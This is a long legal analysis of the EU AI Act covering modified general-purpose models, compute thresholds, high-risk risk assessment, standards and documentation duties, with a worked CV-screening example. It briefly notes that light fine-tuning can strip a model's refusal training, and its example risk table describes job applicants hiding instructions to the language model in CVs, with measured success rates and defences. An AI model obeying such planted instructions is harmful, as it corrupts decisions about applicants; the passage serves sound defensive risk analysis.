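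The developer's best argument is that the Commission considered a stricter rule and dropped it. The 2025 consultation draft distinguished "new versions" of a model from "new distinct models", which each needed their own documentation and, where relevant, systemic-risk assessment, as the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explained. Clifford Chance reports that under earlier working documents, a provider's changes to its own model produced a distinct model if they used more than a third of the original training compute. Neither rule is in the final guidelines. Together with paragraph 109, this makes it hard to treat the lenient result as an oversight.

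*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written by the law firm Simmons & Simmons shortly before the guidelines came out, makes a practical argument that all modified versions of an older model should share its deadline. A company cannot usefully document a change to a model's architecture, for example, if there is no regulatory documentation of the original. The firm also thought that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary and hard to apply.

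The case against is that Article 111(3) gives extra time to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the 2026 version was not. The guidelines cannot extend an exception that the legislators wrote narrowly. Besides, the Commission took the idea of a lifecycle from recitals 114 and 115, where the legislators used it to make providers keep assessing and securing their models after release. It would be odd if the same idea let a developer release a much more dangerous version and wait a year before assessing it.

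The guidelines' treatment of the original developer is also hard to reconcile with their reasoning about other companies. The European Commission expects the systemic risk to differ significantly if another company modifies a model using more than a third of the original compute. The same training should have the same effect when the original developer does it. The Commission might answer that the original developer already has to track the risk throughout the model's life, but for an older model that duty does not apply until August 2027.

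On the law alone, the stronger argument is that a version with dangerous new capabilities does not keep the existing model's deadline. In practice the developer will probably keep that deadline, because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Clifford Chance is more cautious, saying that the guidelines "lend weight" to the developer's position and recommending a look at all the available documents when the answer is unclear. The dispute matters only until 2 August 2027, when both versions must comply.

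Until then, the rule is hard for outsiders to check, because developers do not always disclose which pre-training run a new version comes from, and a new product name does not show whether the run is new. Developers often make small models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so a developer might argue that a small model released in 2026 is part of a large one from 2024.

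The same update can be treated differently for two companies. If the developer's new version replaces the old one in the hiring tool, the developer still has the same model under the guidelines, but the software firm has probably made a significant change to its system.

### What if another company modifies the model?

A *downstream modifier* is a company that alters another company's general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it. Under paragraphs 60 to 64 of the guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model.

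If the original model took 4×10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is about 1.33×10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider if it uses 1.5×10^25 FLOP (37.5% of the original compute), but not if it uses 10^24 FLOP (2.5%).

Developers often keep their compute figures secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the test uses one third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The lower threshold is the Commission's rough minimum for a model to count as general-purpose.

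| Original model | Compute used to train it (FLOP) | The modifier becomes a provider above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 4×10^25 | 1.33×10^25 |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | 3.33×10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | 9×10^24 | 3×10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | Unknown | 3.33×10^22 |

A company that does not know the original model's training compute can therefore face a much lower limit. If it used 5×10^24 FLOP to modify the first model in the table, it would exceed the limit only if it did not know the original compute. For the model without systemic risk, the limit drops to a ninetieth of what it would be if the compute were known. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the developer for the figure, or to seriously try to estimate it.

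The European Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small model on the same data. It expected few modifiers to reach the limit in 2025, and more to reach it as companies use more compute for modifications.

However, a change can be dangerous even if it uses little compute. A short round of fine-tuning, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that such a change significantly affects systemic risk. But a modifier who relies only on that figure would not expect this finding.

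If the software firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's API and never holds the model's parameters, the Commission may treat the developer as the one modifying it. A company that stays far below the one-third compute threshold can still change its own product significantly. For example, fine-tuning a language model on past hiring decisions will almost never make the software firm a model provider, but the hiring tool could easily lose its exemption under Article 111(2).

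A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Its technical documentation covers the changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier from outside the EU may also need an authorised representative in the EU.

If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and comply with Article 55, which requires an assessment of systemic risks. The Commission does not limit that assessment to the modification, and such a limit would make little sense because new training can interact with abilities the model already had.

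Article 111(3) covers a modified model that was itself on the market before 2 August 2025. If only the original model was on the market by then, the modifier probably has to comply from the day it releases its version. The European Commission counts only work by or for the original provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. Clifford Chance reads the guidelines the same way, though it expects difficulties in practice. Simmons & Simmons had called for the opposite, partly because downstream companies could face lawsuits over small changes while the original model was still protected. The one-third test removes most of that worry, since small changes do not normally make the company that makes them a provider.

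The rules still treat large changes differently depending on who makes them. If a competitor takes an openly available model from 2024, trains it with 1.5×10^25 FLOP and releases it in 2026, the competitor must assess its systemic risks immediately. The original developer could do the same training on the same model and, on the Commission's reading, wait until August 2027 to do the assessment. The competitor would also have to work without the original developer's documentation for downstream companies, because that is not due until August 2027 either.

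## What must a risk assessment of a high-risk system contain?

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new high-risk system, or a significantly changed version of a system that was exempt until then. The provider first decides whether the system is high-risk. If it is, the provider follows the risk management process in Article 9 and records the results in documents that an authority can demand later. For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company has to read those documents before the system goes on sale.

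### Is the system high-risk?

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that one of the Annex I laws requires an outside body to assess. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. The amended text, which the European Union published in July 2026, excludes software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, an AI feature that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but one that decides when the doors may close would still count as a safety component.

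Systems outside regulated products are high-risk if their intended purpose appears in Annex III of the original Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The recruitment entry includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. An HR program that only books rooms for interviews is not on the list.

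Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and therefore on how the provider describes it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, high-risk uses count as part of the intended purpose if the instructions, contracts and sales material present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. For example, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by banning use in recruitment in its terms of service if its website shows a recruiter using the product.

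On that reading, many general office assistants would be high-risk unless their providers changed their marketing. A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and that a provider who doesn't mention recruitment hasn't specified it as a use. Article 25's rule on customers who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one would also apply to few cases if most general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start.

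The European Commission published the guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline in Article 6(5). According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have adopted one by early December. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who classifies a system differently should write down why.

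### When is a listed system not high-risk?

The exception in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk covers, for example, systems that do not materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a uniform format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished job advertisement.
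- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so the software firm from the earlier examples cannot use this route. A tool that summarises CVs is less clear-cut. If it only lists degrees and dates, the firm has a good argument that it isn't profiling, but a line on each candidate's "leadership potential" would probably be profiling.

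The Act prescribes no format for the assessment the provider must document. A useful record would state the system's intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on, what recruiters do with the output, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The European Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but the legislators kept it and removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public can therefore see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

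### Identifying and estimating the risks

Under Article 9, a risk assessment starts with the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider knows of or can reasonably foresee when customers use the system as intended. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard for the whole process, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). It has no legal force yet, but it explains in more detail than the Act how a provider might carry out the process.

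Under the draft, providers trace each risk from a hazard, through a scenario and a hazardous situation, to a harm. In the hiring tool, the hazard could be training data from years in which employers favoured men. The tool learns to reward career paths that are more common among men, a qualified woman applies through it, and she loses the chance of an interview. Writing out the chain helps the firm find several points where it could prevent the harm.

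Article 9 concerns risks to people affected by the system, such as a job applicant who is denied an interview because of a biased ranking. The draft does not cover risks to the company, such as a customer suing over that ranking. Many firms already keep a register of these legal and commercial risks, but it is at best a starting point.

Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, both in intended use and under *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. This is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. According to the draft standard, it can be unintentional. For example, if a hiring tool's instructions require human review, a recruiter who is short of time and rejects the bottom half of the ranking unread is misusing the tool. Any firm that sells such a tool should expect this.

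Article 9 is badly drafted on whether the provider must do anything about misuse. The step on choosing measures refers only to risks from the first step, which covers intended use. Read alone, it would let the software firm estimate the harm from recruiters who skip the review and then do nothing about it. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks from all the steps, and recital 65 mentions mitigation measures for misuse as well, so the better reading is that the firm must act. Under the same recital, measures against misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, although the legislators encourage providers to consider it.

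The provider also has to use the data it collects after release to look for other risks. This step comes last for a new product, but a firm whose tool has been on the market for years can start with it, because complaints, support tickets and shortlisting records show which foreseeable risks have already occurred.

### Choosing measures and judging what remains

Article 9 of the Act sets an order for the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when a design change would have worked. For example, if recruiters reject people in bulk without reading their CVs, the provider should consider removing the bulk-reject button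 before adding a warning against using it.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", but the legislators weakened this to as far as "technically feasible". They also required the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9(5) lists both requirements, so it seems to require a further reduction where one is technically feasible, even if the risk is already acceptable. Some lawyers disagree and conclude that a provider can stop once the remaining risk is acceptable. The article also refers to "appropriate" measures and to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, so a very expensive change that reduces risk only slightly is probably not compulsory.

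The measures can also work against each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider this. Deleting names and dates of birth from CVs may reduce bias, but it also makes bias harder to measure. The firm would need to keep that information separate from the ranking process and use it only for testing.

The hardest part is deciding which risks are acceptable. The Act gives no figures, and neither does the draft standard, which requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company that wants to sell the system therefore sets its own limit. This is normal in product safety, where a medical device may carry some risk and doctors can weigh a side effect against a cure. It works less well for fundamental rights. An applicant who loses an interview because of her sex gains nothing from the tool in return, and discrimination is unlawful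 even when it is rare. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which suggests that its drafters saw the difficulty.

A provider will probably need two kinds of limit. For errors that affect everyone, such as a misread date, it can set a tolerable rate. For differences between groups, it should use a numerical limit only to decide whether a measured gap is distinguishable from chance. If one group does fare worse than another, the provider should look for the cause and remove it.

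### Testing against limits set in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. If the provider chose its thresholds after seeing the results, almost any tool could pass. The thresholds also have to allow for the uncertainty of the test. For a CV-screening tool, a measured gap of one percentage point between men and women means little if the provider tested only a few hundred CVs.

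The choice of metric can determine whether a tool appears to discriminate. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a sign of discrimination. The tool selects 88% of qualified women and 92% of qualified men, a ratio of about 96%, so it passes. Yet it wrongly rejects qualified women one and a half times as often as qualified men. The provider should therefore record why it chose its metric, and Annex IV requires it to describe why the metric is appropriate.

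Some of these tests need sensitive data. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on an applicant's ethnic origin, but not to data on sex, which a CV often reveals. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, exceptionally allows a provider to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would be sufficient. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them when it has finished. The article also covers systems that are not subject to the high-risk requirements, so the provider of an exempt hiring tool can use it to check for ethnic bias years before a redesign.

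Article 9 also requires the provider to consider effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the tool to select apprentices. A company that already runs a risk process under other EU law, such as a manufacturer of medical devices, may combine it with the Article 9 process.

### Where the provider records the results

The main record is the *technical documentation* under Article 11. The provider must write it before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include:

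- the system's purpose, design and development, including the origin of the training data
- its expected accuracy, overall and for the groups it is meant for
- the test procedures and metrics, with dated and signed test reports
- a detailed description of the risk management system
- the changes the provider has made over the system's life
- the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, how it met the requirements instead
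- the plan for monitoring the system after release

The draft standard also provides for a *risk management file*, the set of records the process produces, including the test plan. Article 9 requires documentation but doesn't mention such a file. Keeping one is still sensible, because readers of the technical documentation will want to follow each risk from its identification to the final test. Small and medium-sized companies, and since the Omnibus slightly larger ones too, may use a shorter form for the technical documentation, which the Commission has to provide.

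The *quality management system* under Article 17 describes how the company works, including who approves design changes, who handles complaints, how the company manages data, and which managers are responsible for each task. It includes the risk management process. Technical documentation covers only one AI system, so a firm with two products needs two sets, but it can use the same quality management system for both. The firm may scale its quality management system to its size, as long as this does not lower the level of protection.

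Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life after release. Much of that data will come from deployers. With a hiring tool, for example, only the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. The provider should therefore write data sharing into its contracts. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, which is three months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

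Monitoring can also uncover a *serious incident*, which the provider must report to an authority. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can be reportable.

### Who checks the assessment before release?

Under Article 43, the provider carries out the conformity assessment in most cases. For Annex III systems outside biometrics, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. An authority may review the file later, but nobody has to approve it first.

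The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people from their faces, may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must carry out the assessment. Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. If that law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

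The software firm can therefore do its own assessment of its hiring tool, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late, a maker of facial recognition software has to use a notified body, which costs more and takes longer.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out their own assessment before they first use a high-risk system, because the provider cannot know everything about how its customers will use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, in all Annex III areas except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

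A town council that buys the hiring tool has to do this assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys it does not. The article's literal wording also covers a private hospital that uses the tool to screen nurses' CVs, because the hospital provides a public service, even though hiring is not part of that service.

The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
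- which groups of people the system will affect
- the specific harms those groups may suffer
- how its staff will supervise the system
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain

Here the council can answer questions the provider could not, such as whether the council has enough staff to read the lowest-ranked applications. It does not have to repeat the provider's tests and can use the provider's information on the system's limits. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

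Much of this overlaps with the impact assessment under data protection law. Since the Omnibus, the deployer may refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire for the purpose. But the two documents differ in scope. A data protection assessment usually starts from the processing of personal data, and a council could complete one without asking whether a rejected applicant can challenge the ranking.

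### The European standards in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard's publication in July as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists it as having legal effect from 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The October 2025 draft, which iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has clauses on design changes, suppliers, monitoring and incidents. A company can add these to an existing quality system, such as one based on the general standard ISO 9001.

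A provider that follows EN 18286 should have a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. There is a slight legal doubt because Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The Omnibus did not correct this wording, but it added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections, so an authority is unlikely to object.

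The presumption does not extend to Article 9. A company can have an excellent procedure for managing risks and still misjudge a particular one.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026, and the German standards body collected comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took a year from its draft to its citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around May 2027, seven months before the rules start to apply to hiring tools. It could take longer, because the draft relies on another unfinished standard, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and because acceptable risk to fundamental rights is a harder subject than the company procedures in EN 18286.

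CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the national members support it at the comment stage. Their comments are then left for the next version, so a first edition could acquire legal effect while known objections are still open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman called in November 2026 for more transparency in how the standards are developed.

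Until the Commission cites a risk management standard, a provider has to show directly how it meets Article 9. The provider can use the draft standard as a checklist, but the text may change without notice, according to its cover page. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is a good model for the process, and the draft takes its definition of the risk management file from the European edition. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. If the standards remain late, the Commission could adopt *common specifications*, which would give that presumption. Its planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements would help providers interpret the requirements but would not give the presumption.

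### Example: a CV-screening tool from 2024

Suppose a software firm has sold a CV-screening tool since 2024. It trained the tool on its customers' past hiring decisions and has not changed the design. In June 2028, it wants to replace the scoring component with another company's language model and keep using the old hiring decisions to tune the ranking. The replacement would very probably end the tool's exemption, so the firm would need a complete assessment before release.

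The firm's risk file might include the three rows below. The figures are invented, and the last column marks what the firm has to reconstruct from the years before the redesign.

| Risk | Error rate before measures | Measure | Residual risk | To reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool leaves out qualified women more often than qualified men | 12% of women and 8% of men, with 2,000 CVs from each group | Stop the tool from marking down career breaks | 8.5% of women and 7.5% of men: within the limit | Where the old hiring decisions came from and how the firm selected them; the error rates of the 2024 version |
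| Applicants hide instructions to the language model in their CVs | 90 of 500 manipulated CVs (18%) wrongly reached the shortlist | Remove invisible text and separate the CV from the ranking instructions | 6 of 500 (1.2%): within the limit | Nothing, because the old version did not follow instructions in text |
| Recruiters reject low-ranked applicants without reading their CVs | Recruiters missed 70 of 100 ranking errors planted by the firm | Remove the bulk-reject button and show the CV before the score | 38 of 100: above the limit of 20, so not acceptable | Complaints and usage records from customers since 2024 |

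For the first row, two experienced recruiters decided which applicants were qualified, without seeing their names or sex. Before testing, the firm decided that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between women and men must be below three percentage points. After the change, the measured gap is 1.0 point, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way, so the upper end is 2.7 points and the tool passes. With 400 CVs from each group instead of 2,000, the same error rates would give a margin of about 3.8 points, and the tool would fail. The limit therefore gives the firm a reason to test on more CVs.

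Passing does not prove that the tool is fair. The real gap could still be more than two points, and the tool wrongly leaves out 85 of every 1,000 qualified women. The firm should look at what those applications have in common. A small overall gap could also hide a problem with a combination of characteristics, such as much worse results for women over 50.

In the third row, the firm has to find another measure before it can release the tool. Article 9 puts design changes ahead of training recruiters, even though training would be easier. The firm could, for example, have the tool place some low-ranked applicants at random among the top candidates, so that recruiters have to read their applications. It would then repeat the test with new planted errors.

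The risks also affect each other, which is why Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall risk as well. The error rates in the first row are easier to accept if a recruiter reads the rejected applications and notices mistakes. If recruiters skip that review, the mistakes go uncorrected. The third row shows that this check is failing, so the firm should not rely on it to call the first risk acceptable.

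Reconstruction is easiest if the firm kept a working copy of the 2024 version. It can then run the old tool on the new test set to see whether the redesign made the tool perform better or worse. The origin of the hiring decisions is harder to establish. Contracts, old emails and the code history may show which employers supplied the data and what the firm removed, but the people who made those choices may have left. If the firm cannot find out, the safest course is to stop using that data in the new version. The firm also needs information about the language model from its supplier, and should request it well before June 2028.

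The firm cannot now produce a test plan from 2024 that it never wrote, but it does not need one because the assessment concerns the 2028 version. It can still set the limits for that version before it runs the tests. It should put the real date on every reconstructed record and note which parts rest on memory. An authority can work with a gap that the firm discloses, but a document that looks older than it is would make the authority doubt all the others.

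## What must the provider of any general-purpose model document?

The software firm cannot finish its risk file without facts about the language model inside its hiring tool, and the model's developer holds most of them. Article 53 of the Act determines what the developer must write down and who may see it. The provider of a general-purpose model has four duties:

- to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request
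- to give companies that build on the model the information they need
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of models with systemic risk have the same four duties, but only Article 55 requires them to assess that risk.

### Technical documentation and evaluation results

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. These include the tasks the provider intends the model for, the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process and the reasons for the main choices. The provider must also describe the training data, the computing power it used and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider may adapt the level of detail to the model's size and risk profile.

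Article 53 and Annex XI don't quite match on evaluation. Article 53 requires the documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI lists those results only in its second section, which covers models with systemic risk and also requires the criteria, metrics and methods behind the results. The better reading is that every provider must record the results it has, since the annex only sets a minimum, but only providers of systemic-risk models must give the detailed account of methods. Neither text specifies what providers of other models must test, so their documentation could contain scores for mathematics and coding but nothing about bias.

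The Code of Practice includes a *Model Documentation Form* that providers can use for both the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. The form recommends only 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process, and it has no field for evaluation results, which Article 53 requires. Providers should attach these results to the form, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

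### Who sees what?

Each field of the form shows who may receive the information. These are some of the main ones:

| Information | Companies that build on the model | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
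| Number of parameters | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range | Two significant figures |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | No | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Energy used for training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Yes | No | No |

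Companies that build on the model should receive the documentation meant for them without having to ask. The AI Office receives information only on request and must state its legal basis and purpose. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Providers that have signed the Code also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

Two of the gaps in the first column matter in practice. A company that wants to fine-tune the model doesn't learn the training compute from the form, although it needs that figure to work out whether it will become a provider itself. The software firm doesn't learn what the developer did about bias in the training data. An authority checking the hiring tool can get this information through the AI Office, so it may know more about the model than the firm whose assessment it is reviewing.

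The form is only a starting point, however. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum information that these companies must receive. Article 53 also requires that the information give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the Code, signatories answer requests for such additional information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

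### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Many publishers reserve it with a machine-readable notice on their websites. Article 53 requires the provider to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

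A provider can use one copyright policy for all its models, but must apply it throughout each model's life. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy. The public learns about it mainly from the summary of training content, where the provider must describe how it respected rightsholders' reservations of rights.

### The public summary of training content

The summary is the only one of the four documents that everyone can read. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its format, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must use it. The template begins with the model's name, its release date in the EU, and the languages and types of content in the training data. It then asks about each source of data:

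| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites that the provider crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, the period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
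| Users | Whether it trained on their conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Output of other AI models | Names of general-purpose models on the market, information about any others |
| Other sources, such as digitised books | A description in words |

Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The last part of the template covers copyright reservations and the removal of illegal content.

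The provider must publish the summary on its website by the day of release, and wherever else it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The summary covers all stages of training, but the provider can leave out documents that the model only looks up while answering a question.

The template lets providers stay vague about much of this. The middle option for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold range. Providers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type they used. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens from public datasets would not have to name a collection of books with 200 billion.

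The rule on domains also has a gap. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The template treats it as a public dataset, so the provider has to name the archive but not the websites in it. A newspaper whose articles reached the model this way may not find its domain listed. A small website can also fall outside the top 10%. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

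The Commission's defence is that the Act requires a summary, which recital 107 describes as comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". The Commission also had to protect trade secrets, which explains why licensed data gets so little space, since the rightsholders concerned already know about their own contracts. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for a range as wide as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, because a somewhat narrower range would hardly help a competitor.

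### Open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't need an authorised representative there. The exemption depends on three conditions:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The parameters and information on the architecture and usage are public.
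- The provider does not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.

Many models described as "open" fail the first condition. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. A qualifying licence can require users to credit the developer and can place proportionate safety restrictions on particular uses.

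The third condition also excludes providers that offer the model only on their own website and show advertisements there, or that collect users' personal data for anything other than security. Providers may still offer optional paid support.

The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the public summary, because publishing a model's parameters does not reveal what the developer trained it on. It does not apply at all to models with systemic risk.

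If the software firm chooses an open model, it can inspect and test the model freely and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But Article 53 does not require the developer to answer the firm's questions. In the Act's original wording, the duty in Article 25(4) to agree on information in writing did extend to open-source general-purpose models. It is hard to see how that would work when thousands of companies have downloaded a model without contacting the developer.

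### Missing records for older models

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53. Some will find that their records are incomplete, or that they trained on websites whose owners had objected.

Paragraph 111 of the Commission's guidelines deals with this. Providers of these older models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" data (remove its influence after training), in any of three cases:

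- It is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is not available.
- Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must clearly disclose and justify such cases in its copyright policy and in the public summary. Read literally, the paragraph exempts providers only from retraining and unlearning. The notice that accompanies the template is clearer about relief for missing information. If a provider cannot supply part of the summary "despite their best efforts", because the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, it may leave a gap but must state and justify the omission.

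The Commission does not define best efforts or a disproportionate burden. A statement that "some information is no longer available" would presumably not be enough. To take an invented example, a more useful disclosure would explain that the provider collected 30% of its web text before March 2023 and did not record the domains. It would add that the provider searched its backups, found that a contractor had deleted the original files, and estimated the missing domains from a sample of the processed text. Such an explanation fits in the template's boxes for additional comments.

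This relief covers only training and data, so it does not excuse a provider from assessing systemic risk. There would be little reason to excuse that, because a developer that cannot reconstruct what it scraped in 2022 can still test what the model can do today. Paragraph 111 doesn't mention the technical documentation either, but those requirements have some flexibility. For example, Annex XI allows the provider to estimate energy consumption from the computing power it used.

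Nor does paragraph 111 make earlier copying lawful. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a publisher can still sue for copyright infringement.

### What can the maker of a high-risk system find out?

Suppose the software firm wants to launch a new hiring tool in December 2027 that uses a language model from 2024. The firm begins its risk file in January 2027 and asks the model's developer how the model performs on CVs in different languages, whether the developer tested it for bias against women, and how easily hidden instructions in a document can mislead it.

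The developer does not have to answer yet. Its Article 53 duties for its 2024 model start in August 2027, and Article 25(4) is one of the high-risk rules, which do not apply to hiring tools until December. If the developer has signed the Code, the firm could point to the 14-day commitment. But the Code's measures serve to fulfil Article 53 and refer to the time when a signatory releases a model, so the developer could reasonably reply that they do not cover this model yet.

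A complaint to the AI Office would not help either if the provider's duty has not begun, because the provider has not broken it. Companies that build on a model may complain if its provider breaks the rules, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Until August, the firm depends on what the developer has already published, such as test results and terms of use, and on what it can negotiate. A large customer may get answers as a condition of its contract, but a small firm on standard terms probably won't. The firm could instead choose a model released since August 2025, whose developer has owed it information from the start. With the older model, the firm has four months between the two deadlines. That is enough time if its questions are ready on 2 August and the answers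 contain no surprises, but not enough to switch to another model and repeat the tests.

The developer may be unable to answer some questions because it never kept the records. The firm should then write in its risk file what it doesn't know and test the tool more thoroughly in that area. The firm's own tests matter more than the developer's answers, because even a perfect account of the training data would not show whether the finished tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The developer's help is most valuable on points the firm cannot test, such as when the model will change or whether its training data included the CVs in a public test set.

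The public summary can help a little. The firm can see which languages the training data covered and, if the provider supplied it, information on regions or demographic groups. If almost all the text was English, the firm knows to test Polish and Portuguese CVs separately.

### How completely have providers complied?

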